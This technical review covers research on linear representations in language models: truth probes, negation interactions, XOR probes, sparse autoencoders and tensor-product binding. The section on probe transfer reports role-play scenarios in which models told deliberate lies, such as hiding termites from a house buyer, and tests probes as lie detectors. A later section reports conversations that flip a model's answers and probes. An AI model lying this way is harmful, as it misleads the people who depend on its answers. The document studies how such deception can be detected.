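Plots of the hidden states along the directions of greatest variation showed that, in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the step from false to true pointed in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. In somewhat later layers the two steps were roughly at right angles, and later still they lined up. The steps from false to true for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" also pointed in opposite directions in this model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

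Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a formula that accounts for this pattern. They approximate the hidden state of a statement in dataset i as

h ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector μ_i is the average for the dataset, which covers one topic and is either all affirmative or all negated. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction.

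In this report's notation, μ_i is the grand mean plus a component for the dataset, τ t_G is the concept component for truth, and τp t_P is the interaction term. Like any interaction, τp averages to zero over true and false statements, and over affirmative and negated ones, so no sum of a truth component and a negation component can reproduce it.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1) and the averages are zero. The cell means are then:

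| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on the affirmative statements learns the direction (2, 2). It scores true affirmative statements at 4, false ones at −4, and all negated statements at 0. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements learns (2, 0) and ranks every pair correctly.

More generally, the step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Their dot product is 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). If the steps are at right angles, as in the middle of LLaMA-2-13B, then t_G and t_P are equally long, and the interaction accounts for half of the variation that depends on truth. If the steps are equally long and opposite, the interaction accounts for all of that variation.

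The interaction between truth and negation shrinks with depth, whereas in the Markov-chain models and in Pythia the interaction grew. The difference may come from the choice of factors. The product τp is +1 exactly when the city and country match, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a direction represents "close association", such as the association between Beijing and China. If we instead label the same four cells by match and negation, t_P becomes the concept component for match and t_G becomes the interaction, which now grows with depth. We would expect this if the model first represents whether the city and country match, then combines that with "not" to compute whether the statement is true.

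### How well the truth probes transferred

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, leaving out one topic at a time and testing on it. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction's AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. Because this reversal appeared on topics left out of training, a coincidence in one topic, such as the number of Chinese cities, can't explain it.

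A direction learned only from affirmative statements about cities generalized to affirmative statements about science but not to negated statements. The formula explains this failure because the direction was a mixture of t_G and t_P.

For their own classifier, called TTPD, they used the general truth direction together with a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. The second direction corrects the threshold, which the shift between the two datasets would otherwise make wrong. They compared TTPD with three other methods. Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe, and the difference-of-means probe uses the average true statement minus the average false one. Contrast-consistent search needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation. All four methods had both affirmative and negated statements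 in their training data:

| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play responses |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

The role-play responses came from scenarios that sometimes gave the model a reason to lie, such as selling a house with termites. One researcher sorted the responses by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Logistic regression matched TTPD on new topics but did much worse on these responses, so good transfer to similar sentences doesn't guarantee transfer to very different ones. Its score on them also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

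Truth interacts with topic as well as with negation. When Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. But a direction learned from what remained of the hidden states for affirmative and negated statements about cities didn't work on other topics.

The size of this leftover is hard to judge. Two directions, which closely match t_G and t_P, account for a little over 60% of the variation among the averages of the true and false statements in each affirmative and negated dataset. The direction matching t_G accounts for the larger share, so at least 30%. The remaining variation presumably includes the interaction between truth and topic, along with noise. In the original hidden states, the two directions together account for only about 10% of the variation.

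Probes can nevertheless transfer between very different subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons that used both "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

They also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text rather than truth. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was −0.89, because the model assigns too little probability to "not" being followed by something false. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets like this one, so truth probes that work on them must use something other than the text's probability.

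### Probes for arbitrary exclusive-ors

By the earlier proof, a linear probe can't reliably read the exclusive-or of two properties whose representations add. It classifies at most three of the four cell means correctly, or 75%. Marks expected probes to fail at this for unrelated properties and ran an experiment to prove it.

He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements about cities and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states at the full stop in layer 14. To his surprise, the probes predicted the exclusive-or of even unrelated properties, such as "Alice" and "not", with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

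The exclusive-or of whether a statement is true and whether it contains "not" has an obvious use, because it holds exactly when the city and country match. No such explanation is available for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not".

In another version, the text was random sentences followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Marks recorded the hidden state at the last word and again found that a probe could recover the exclusive-or of the two choices. This version is close to the question of whether a concept and a token add, because the last word is the current token and the other property comes from the context. The result is strong evidence that the token and the contextual property don't simply add.

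The interaction may still be small, because a probe's accuracy doesn't measure the size of the interaction. In the experiment with "Alice" and "Bob", negation varied along the first principal component and the name along the third, but their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

The size matters for transfer. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements by Alice and apply it to statements by Bob. Write θ for the part of the truth shift that both speakers share and γ for the part that reverses between them. If the two are at right angles, a difference-of-means probe learns θ + γ, and its gap on Bob's statements is proportional to

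(θ + γ) · (θ − γ) = ‖θ‖² − ‖γ‖²

The gap on Bob's statements is zero if γ is as long as θ, but still 60% of the gap on Alice's if γ is half as long. In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but a probe trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. The interaction between truth and speaker must therefore be small compared with the one between truth and negation, at least along the directions the probes used.

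Why would a model represent such useless combinations at all? Readers proposed several answers in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*:

- The model may compute each property slightly differently when the other is present. For example, an attention head that copies information about both has less capacity for each. A small but consistent difference would be enough for a probe.
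- Some combinations may be useful. Combining other properties with "not" could help the model predict text, even if it uses only a few of the results.
- Early layers may compute many combinations because they can't tell which ones later layers will need.
- The exclusive-or may be a by-product of redundancy. One reader passed artificial vectors through small random networks, and a probe could read exclusive-ors only if the input contained many copies of each property.

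Marks leaned towards the explanation that the model may compute many useful properties, each weakly correlated with some combination of the two features, and that a probe could add up these weak signals. He had already tested whether the architecture alone could explain the result by shuffling the numbers within each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices. Probes could still read the name and the presence of "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than the 75% baseline, so training must contribute something.

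The effect may not be universal. One reader repeated the experiment on another model, using the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the probe for the exclusive-or was only 75% accurate, although the probes for the separate properties were over 90% accurate. Another reported that accuracy on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Both attempts were informal, and the first reader expressed low confidence in the result.

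### Probes that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied truth probes to long conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and supplied both possible answers in turn. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at "Yes" or "No" to detect whether the answer was factual.

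For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then summed the differences to get what they call the margin. If a conversation only added a fixed vector to every hidden state, it would change both scores by the same amount and leave the margin unchanged. "Yes" was the right answer to half the questions, so a general preference for "Yes" would also cancel out. A change in the margin is therefore evidence of an interaction between the conversation and factuality.

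Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples of wrong answers. The margin on new science questions became negative, meaning the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The first probe might have detected which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was factual, so they added opposite-day prompts to the training data and trained a new probe that worked with or without them.

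They tested this new probe on two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct:

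| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Whether a model has experiences is debatable, so the "correct" answers to some of the consciousness questions are uncertain. Lampinen and colleagues chose the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

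This interaction involves three factors, because the conversation reversed the probe for some questions but not others. A probe trained and tested on general facts would look reliable throughout.

The reversal might disappear if the concept were described differently, as might the interaction between truth and negation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role, and that its hidden states reflect what is factual for that role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin for consciousness questions switched back and forth as the speaker changed, but it changed much less after science-fiction stories. When they added a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved partly back. If the concept were "what this speaker would call true", its direction might be stable, but that would be of little help to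 someone using the probe as a lie detector.

Repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Contrast-consistent search was even less robust: after a long conversation, it often failed on general questions too. In Qwen3 14B, an Alibaba model, Lampinen and colleagues reproduced only the opposite-day result. Qwen3's answers to the consciousness questions were no better than chance even without a conversation, so they had no reliable baseline for the other tests.

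They also steered Gemma with a direction taken from the hidden state just before the answer. Without a conversation, the direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same direction made it more likely to answer "No". For questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after. The study covers only a few conversations, so it can't establish how often such reversals occur in ordinary use.

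### The same hierarchy in different directions

Each concept discussed so far had two values. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains of nested categories, such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. The chains came from five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They asked whether a model represents membership in a category the same way in each domain.

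For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the hidden state of a member, such as "Osaka", to that of its category, "Japan". They ran the map backwards to get a vector for each category, then assigned each new member to the category whose vector had the largest dot product with the member's hidden state. They tested on branches of the hierarchy absent from training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

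They also steered the models with these vectors. For example, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany". They counted the change as successful if "Germany" became more probable than "France". These are the results for two of their four models, on cases where all four knew the right answer:

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: steering | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: steering |
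|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

When Sakata and colleagues applied a map trained on one domain to another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but steering worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The parts of the hidden state that the maps use also overlapped less between domains than within them. The steering results suggest that the directions affecting the output mostly differ between domains, although a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the domains share one representation of hierarchy.

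However, the category vectors were arranged similarly in each domain. Sakata and colleagues compared these arrangements using topological data analysis, which summarises a set of points by the distances at which clusters merge and holes appear. The difference between two hierarchical domains was typically 0.3 to 2.5 on their scale, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may be due to processing, because the category vectors had been passed through a learned map and averaged, whereas the nouns' vectors came directly from the model.

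Even identical shapes wouldn't imply additivity. Rotating a set of points preserves its shape but changes the directions between its points, so domain and level could still interact. This would resemble the fragmented linearity that Sonthalia and colleagues found in image models.

### What probe accuracy can't show

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its training data, rather than because the model represents the concept. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict it. The model can't represent these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

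The additive decomposition explains how even a linear probe can memorise. A random label for each word depends only on the token, so the probe can read it from the token components. In a space of d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels for d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Pythia 1.4B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, far more than a probe needs to memorise labels for the 78 words that Houghton and colleagues studied. A part-of-speech probe could likewise learn that "the" is never a verb without detecting anything that verbs have in common.

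Testing on words absent from training removes this advantage, because one word's random label does not help predict another's. Houghton and colleagues avoided the problem in their noun–verb probes by comparing uses of the same word.

A control task doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each truth probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the model's output doesn't change and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

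Probes trained on cities in LLaMA-2-13B had an effect of 0.77 with the difference of means but 0.13 with logistic regression, although the two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. They can disagree when components overlap, because logistic regression estimates the best direction for reading a concept, while the difference of means estimates the direction in which the concept moves the hidden state.

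A direction can also change the output without being a good probe. The direction separating probable from improbable text had an effect of 0.70, even though it classified true and false statements poorly overall. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated for these Spanish statements. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee a larger effect either. Adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26.

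## Representing combinations that are not sums

A non-zero interaction term shows that a hidden state contains something specific to the combination of a concept and a token, but not how the model encodes it. The model might have a separate vector for each combination, or it might multiply a vector for the concept by a vector for the token. A concept might also occupy several dimensions instead of one, which can look like a failure of linearity without producing any interaction.

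### A dictionary entry for each combination

The studies of parts of speech and plural nouns used sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries can also contain vectors for combinations. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. For a hidden state h, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The first line gives each dictionary entry a weight, which is zero unless the hidden state extends far enough in a particular direction. The second multiplies each entry's vector (d₁, d₂, ...) by its weight and adds the results to a fixed vector b. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most weights at zero, either by penalising the total weight or by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero weights.

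An interaction can appear in this sum as an extra entry. Suppose the hidden state for "the" in mathematical text contains a part for "the", a part for mathematics, and a part specific to the combination. The dictionary can have an entry for each part, with the third active only for "the" in mathematical text. Like the "match" feature in the four-cell example, the third entry represents the interaction, but the hidden state is still not the sum of just the parts for "the" and mathematics.

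Such an entry can appear even without an interaction. Suppose the hidden state is b + t + m, where t stands for "the", m stands for mathematics, and the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Separate entries for t and m reconstruct it with a total weight of 2, while a single entry of length 1 pointing along t + m does so with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total weight therefore favours the combined entry even though the hidden state is a perfect sum. To identify an interaction, researchers have to check whether the combined entry's vector contains anything beyond t and m.

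Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran GPT-2 on single tokens without context and recorded which dictionary entries became strongly active. In larger dictionaries, each entry responded to fewer tokens. Whether a combination has its own entry may similarly depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose, as well as on the model.

### A lookup vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm were concerned that dictionaries use many of their entries to reproduce the current token. They estimated that 35–45% of the entries in medium-sized dictionaries, such as a public one for GPT-2, mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They suggest this happens because some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others in the training text, and because recent tokens largely determine the hidden state. In GPT-2, the hidden state computed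 from only the last three tokens is usually close in direction to the one computed from the whole text.

Their solution is to add a learned vector for the current token:

ĥ = b + lookup(token) + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The fixed vector and the lookup vector together resemble μ + ν_a, the grand mean plus the token component. They may not equal it exactly, because training gives more weight to frequent contexts and the dictionary can still supply part of the token's contribution. The other entries are then mostly free to represent concepts, interactions and context.

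In layer 8 of GPT-2, autoencoders with the lookup table reconstructed hidden states as well as ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active entries. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary autoencoders' final quality in a sixth to a tenth of the training time. Dooms and Wilhelm also replaced the hidden states in Pythia 1.4B with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error rose:

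| Autoencoder | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| With token lookup | 4.5% | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The Pythia autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training could change the gap. In a small blind rating of GPT-2 entries, the entries from autoencoders with a lookup table also seemed to capture more complex patterns. For one type of autoencoder, the average complexity score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 with the lookup table.

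We would expect these gains if the token component is a large part of the hidden state, as Houghton and colleagues found, but they don't show that the interaction is small. If the noun-to-verb shift differs between words, a lookup table with one vector per word can't represent the differences, so the dictionary still needs entries for them. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to sequences of several tokens. A lookup vector for a whole sequence could contain any amount of interaction between its tokens, as could the windows of recent tokens in the Markov experiments.

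### A model built from concept vectors

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to analyse a model after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model with built-in concept vectors, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than always predicting the next one.

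Between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix, a "concept module" rewrites the hidden state as

h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + r

Each K_i is the vector for one of about 33,000 named concepts, and each U_j is the vector for an unnamed concept. The weights k_i and u_j lie between 0 and 1, and small neural networks compute them from h. The residual r is the part of h that the concepts don't capture.

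The equation would hold for any hidden state, because r is defined as the difference. Training makes the concept vectors important by randomly dropping r, which discourages the model from relying on it, and by pushing the weights of named concepts to match labels on the training text. The logits are a linear function of the sum, so each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. If a concept has a weight of 0.5 and its vector has a dot product of 4 with a token's output vector, it adds 2 to that token's logit.

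Madsen and colleagues say that this design in effect builds in the linear representation hypothesis. It gives every concept a direction, but it doesn't guarantee that concept and token add, because each concept's weight depends nonlinearly on the whole hidden state. For example, if "mathematics" has a weight of 0.9 at the word "integral" and 0.2 at "the", the concept moves the two hidden states in the same direction by different amounts. Unnamed concepts could also stand for particular combinations.

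The labels don't encourage equal shifts either, since they apply to whole passages instead of single tokens. If a concept has weights k₁, k₂ and so on at the hidden tokens of a passage, training compares the passage's label with

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Weights of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.92, so one token with a high weight is nearly enough to match the label.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power to measure how it affects performance. They report a small drop that didn't grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

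These are the company's own figures. The benchmark comparison also reflects differences in data and training method, so comparing the model with and without the concept module is better evidence of how much the module reduces performance. Even if a model can be trained to sum concept vectors with little loss in performance, that is weak evidence about whether ordinary models, trained without this constraint, represent a concept and a token additively.

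### Products of tokens and roles

Storing a separate vector for every combination has the same drawback as Yan and colleagues' lookup over pairs, which would need 32 million units for 1,000 tasks and 32,000 tokens. Multiplying vectors requires only one vector per concept and one per token, or 33,000 in this example.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, by Zhang Enyan and Thomas McCoy, uses the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 as an introductory example. If a model represents a sequence by adding up one vector per number, both sequences get the same vector. Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because both sequences contain the same three numbers and the same three positions. To distinguish them, the representation has to record which number is in which position.

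A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in cognitive science, does this by multiplication. Each element, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The representation of a sequence is the sum of these products, so 2, 1, 7 becomes

f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third

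For example, let each filler vector be the number itself, and let the roles be (1, 0) for first and (1, 1) for second. Then "2, 1" is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1), and "1, 2" is (3, 2). The dot product with (1, −1) recovers the first number, 2 or 1, because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. This is a linear operation, like a linear probe.

A neural network might not store these products in exactly this form, so researchers test whether the hidden state is close to W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b for some linear map W and fixed vector b.

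### How additive is a product?

Treat each token a as a filler and each concept k as a role. Write each vector as an average plus a deviation:

f_a = f̄ + f′_a and r_k = r̄ + r′_k

Multiplying out gives

f_a ⊗ r_k = f̄ ⊗ r̄ + f̄ ⊗ r′_k + f′_a ⊗ r̄ + f′_a ⊗ r′_k

The deviations average to zero, so the product's four terms are exactly the constant μ, the concept component θ_k, the token component ν_a and the interaction γ_ka.

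The squared length of a tensor product is the product of the two squared lengths. Suppose f̄ and r̄ each have a squared length of 4, and the deviations have an average squared length of 1. The concept and token components then each have size 4 and the interaction has size 1, so the interaction share is 1/9, or about 11%. If f̄ and r̄ each have a squared length of 1, the share is 1/3. If both are zero, the share is 100%.

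A product can therefore give any three non-zero shares, including a small interaction share, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether the model multiplies. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, the token, concept and interaction shares for nouns and verbs were 67.0%, 8.4% and 24.6%. A product gives these shares if the squared length of f̄ is about 0.34 times that of a typical f′, and the squared length of r̄ is about 2.7 times that of a typical r′.

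The pattern of the concept shifts is more informative. Changing the concept from j to k moves the product by

f_a ⊗ (r_k − r_j)

The shift differs between tokens, but in a regular way. If two tokens have similar fillers, they have similar shifts.

The representation of a whole sequence is a sum with one term for each position, even though each term is a product and so isn't additive in the number and its position. Changing the second number from 1 to 5 adds (f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_second, whatever the other numbers are, so word-analogy arithmetic works on whole sequences.

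A linear probe may still fail to recover all the information in such a sum. Zhang and McCoy trained a small recurrent network to reverse sequences of six numbers, each with 20 possible values. Linear probes on its hidden state identified the first number only 59% of the time. But when Zhang and McCoy replaced the hidden state with a fitted sum of products, the network still reversed over 99.9% of the sequences correctly, so the sum contained information that the probes missed.

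### Fitting products to sentences

Zhang and McCoy then fitted the formula to sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef." They used every combination of 77 occupations as subject, 5 verbs, and the same 77 occupations as object. The table shows how much of the variation the formula explained in sentences that weren't used to fit it:

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Sentence embedding | 0.94 |
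| EmbeddingGemma | Sentence embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Sentence embedding | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |

For the language models, Zhang and McCoy used the last layer's hidden state at the full stop. They suggest that the fit is lower there because training doesn't explicitly optimise that hidden state to represent the sentence.

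The formula leaves 26–36% of the variation in the language models unexplained. The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so the unexplained part must come from interaction between these three words, unless the fitting procedure missed the best vectors.

The high fits aren't evidence of multiplication either, because a separate vector for each word in each role would fit just as well. Zhang and McCoy represented 82 words with vectors of 128 or 256 dimensions, so the word vectors can be linearly independent, and so can the products. The linear map could then turn "chef as subject" and "chef as object" into any two vectors, even unrelated ones. The R² therefore measures how well a sum of subject, verb and object vectors fits.

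Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to build sparse autoencoders with one entry per word and role, 159 in all. These explained 98–99% of the variation in the language models' hidden states, far more than the formula itself, because an autoencoder computes its weights from the hidden state. "Chef as subject" can therefore have a different weight in every sentence, whereas in the formula it is only present or absent. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct hidden states well even when there is substantial interaction.

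### Combinations left out of the fit

A better test of multiplication is to leave some combinations out of the fitting data. If "professor" appears there only as an object, a product formula can still predict the vector for "professor" as a subject by combining the vector for "professor" with the subject role. This prediction would be impossible if each combination had its own unrelated vector.

Zhang and McCoy ran this test on the three sentence-embedding models, but not on language models. They excluded seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. The average R² was 0.95 on sentences with an excluded combination and 0.97 on other new sentences. This is good evidence that these sentence-embedding models represent a word in related ways in both roles.

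McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the product formula on seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27B. They used lists of five nouns and sentences with two clauses, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the hidden state at the final full stop. They then fitted the formula to the hidden states, leaving out some combinations of word and role, and gave the formula's predictions to the reconstruction network.

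Suppose a text contains three combinations that were missing from the fit. If their vectors were unrelated, the best strategy would be to put the three words into the three remaining places at random, which gives the right order one time in six. For n missing combinations, the chance is 1/n!. The product formula did substantially better than chance in all seven models. McCoy and colleagues also checked the method on artificial models whose structure they knew. It generalised to new combinations only when the models had systematic binding.

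The result makes it unlikely that these language models use only a separate, unrelated vector for each combination of word and role. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models could still also have separate vectors for some combinations. The formula also covers several other ways of binding fillers to roles, so a good fit doesn't identify the exact operation.

The formula can allow accurate reconstruction without capturing the whole hidden state. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real hidden states, but 96% from the formula's approximations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a product structure but implements it imperfectly. The part of the real hidden states that the formula omits could be noise, but it could also include interactions between words.

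They also used the formula to edit GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. A successful edit made the model respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

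These edits changed the hidden states of later tokens as well as those of the word itself. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the word's own hidden states, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much less often. Much of the information about a word's role is therefore at other positions. A table of hidden states at the word itself, like the one Houghton and colleagues used for subjects and objects, can't include that information. The tests at the full stop never varied the current token, so they can't show whether a concept and the current token combine by multiplication.

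### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts have more than two values and don't fit on a single line. The standard example is the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Zhang and McCoy cite work by Engels and colleagues as evidence that models don't represent every concept along one dimension.

Days arranged in a circle cannot be represented along a single "weekday" direction. For example, the seven days could be equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). The step from Monday to Tuesday is then about (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is about (−0.85, 0.19). The steps have the same length but point in directions about 51 degrees apart.

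Representing the days of the week as points on a circle doesn't conflict with additivity. The decomposition has a separate vector θ_k for each value of the concept, and it requires only that these vectors sum to zero, which seven evenly spaced points on a circle do. The step from Monday to Tuesday must be the same for every token, but it can differ from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday.

For example, suppose the context establishes the day, and the current token is "open" or "closed". The hidden state could be a point on the circle plus a vector for the token, with no interaction. If the current token is the name of a day, the circle is a pattern among the token components ν_a, again with no interaction.

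An interaction does arise if the token changes the circle's size or rotates it. Suppose a model has to work out which day comes a given number of days after another, and represents the answer as a point on the circle. If the starting day is at angle α and the delay corresponds to an angle β, the answer is at

(cos(α + β), sin(α + β))

In a table with all seven starting days and delays of zero to six days, the average answer for each starting day is the centre of the circle, and so is the average for each delay. Both main components are therefore zero, and the whole table is interaction.

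This interaction is also a product, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and a similar formula holds for the sine. Each coordinate of the answer is a linear function of the tensor product of (cos α, sin α) and (cos β, sin β). Circular features can be part of a sum when the concepts are independent and part of a product when one concept shifts the other.

### Observations that would distinguish the accounts

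Researchers can distinguish the accounts by how the concept shifts vary between tokens:

| | Separate vectors | Product | Several dimensions, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction term | Present | Present | Zero |
| Same change of concept, different tokens | Shifts differ without a pattern | Shifts depend linearly on the token's vector | Shifts are equal |
| Excluded combination | Unpredictable | Predictable from the token and the concept | Predictable by addition |

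In a simple case, the tokens x, y and z have one-number fillers of 1, 2 and 3, and changing the concept shifts their hidden states by (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). For a fourth token with a filler of 4, a product predicts a shift of (4, 0), while additivity predicts the average of the known shifts, (2, 0). If every combination had an unrelated vector, the known shifts could not be used to predict the fourth.

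To apply this test to nouns and verbs, researchers could fit a single linear map from words' average hidden states as nouns to their average hidden states as verbs, then test it on other words. If the map predicts their shifts better than a constant shift does, the shift depends systematically on the word. If it does no better, the word-specific part of the shift could be a separate vector for each word, or it could follow a pattern that a linear map can't capture.

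The 78 words that Houghton and colleagues studied are probably too few for an unrestricted version of this test, because a linear map could memorise their shifts, just as a probe could memorise their labels. The test would need many more words, or a map restricted to a few dimensions.

The answer may also differ between words. A model could use a product for most combinations and separate vectors for exceptions, such as idioms. The map would then predict most new shifts well but fail on the exceptions, so researchers should report errors for individual words as well as the average.
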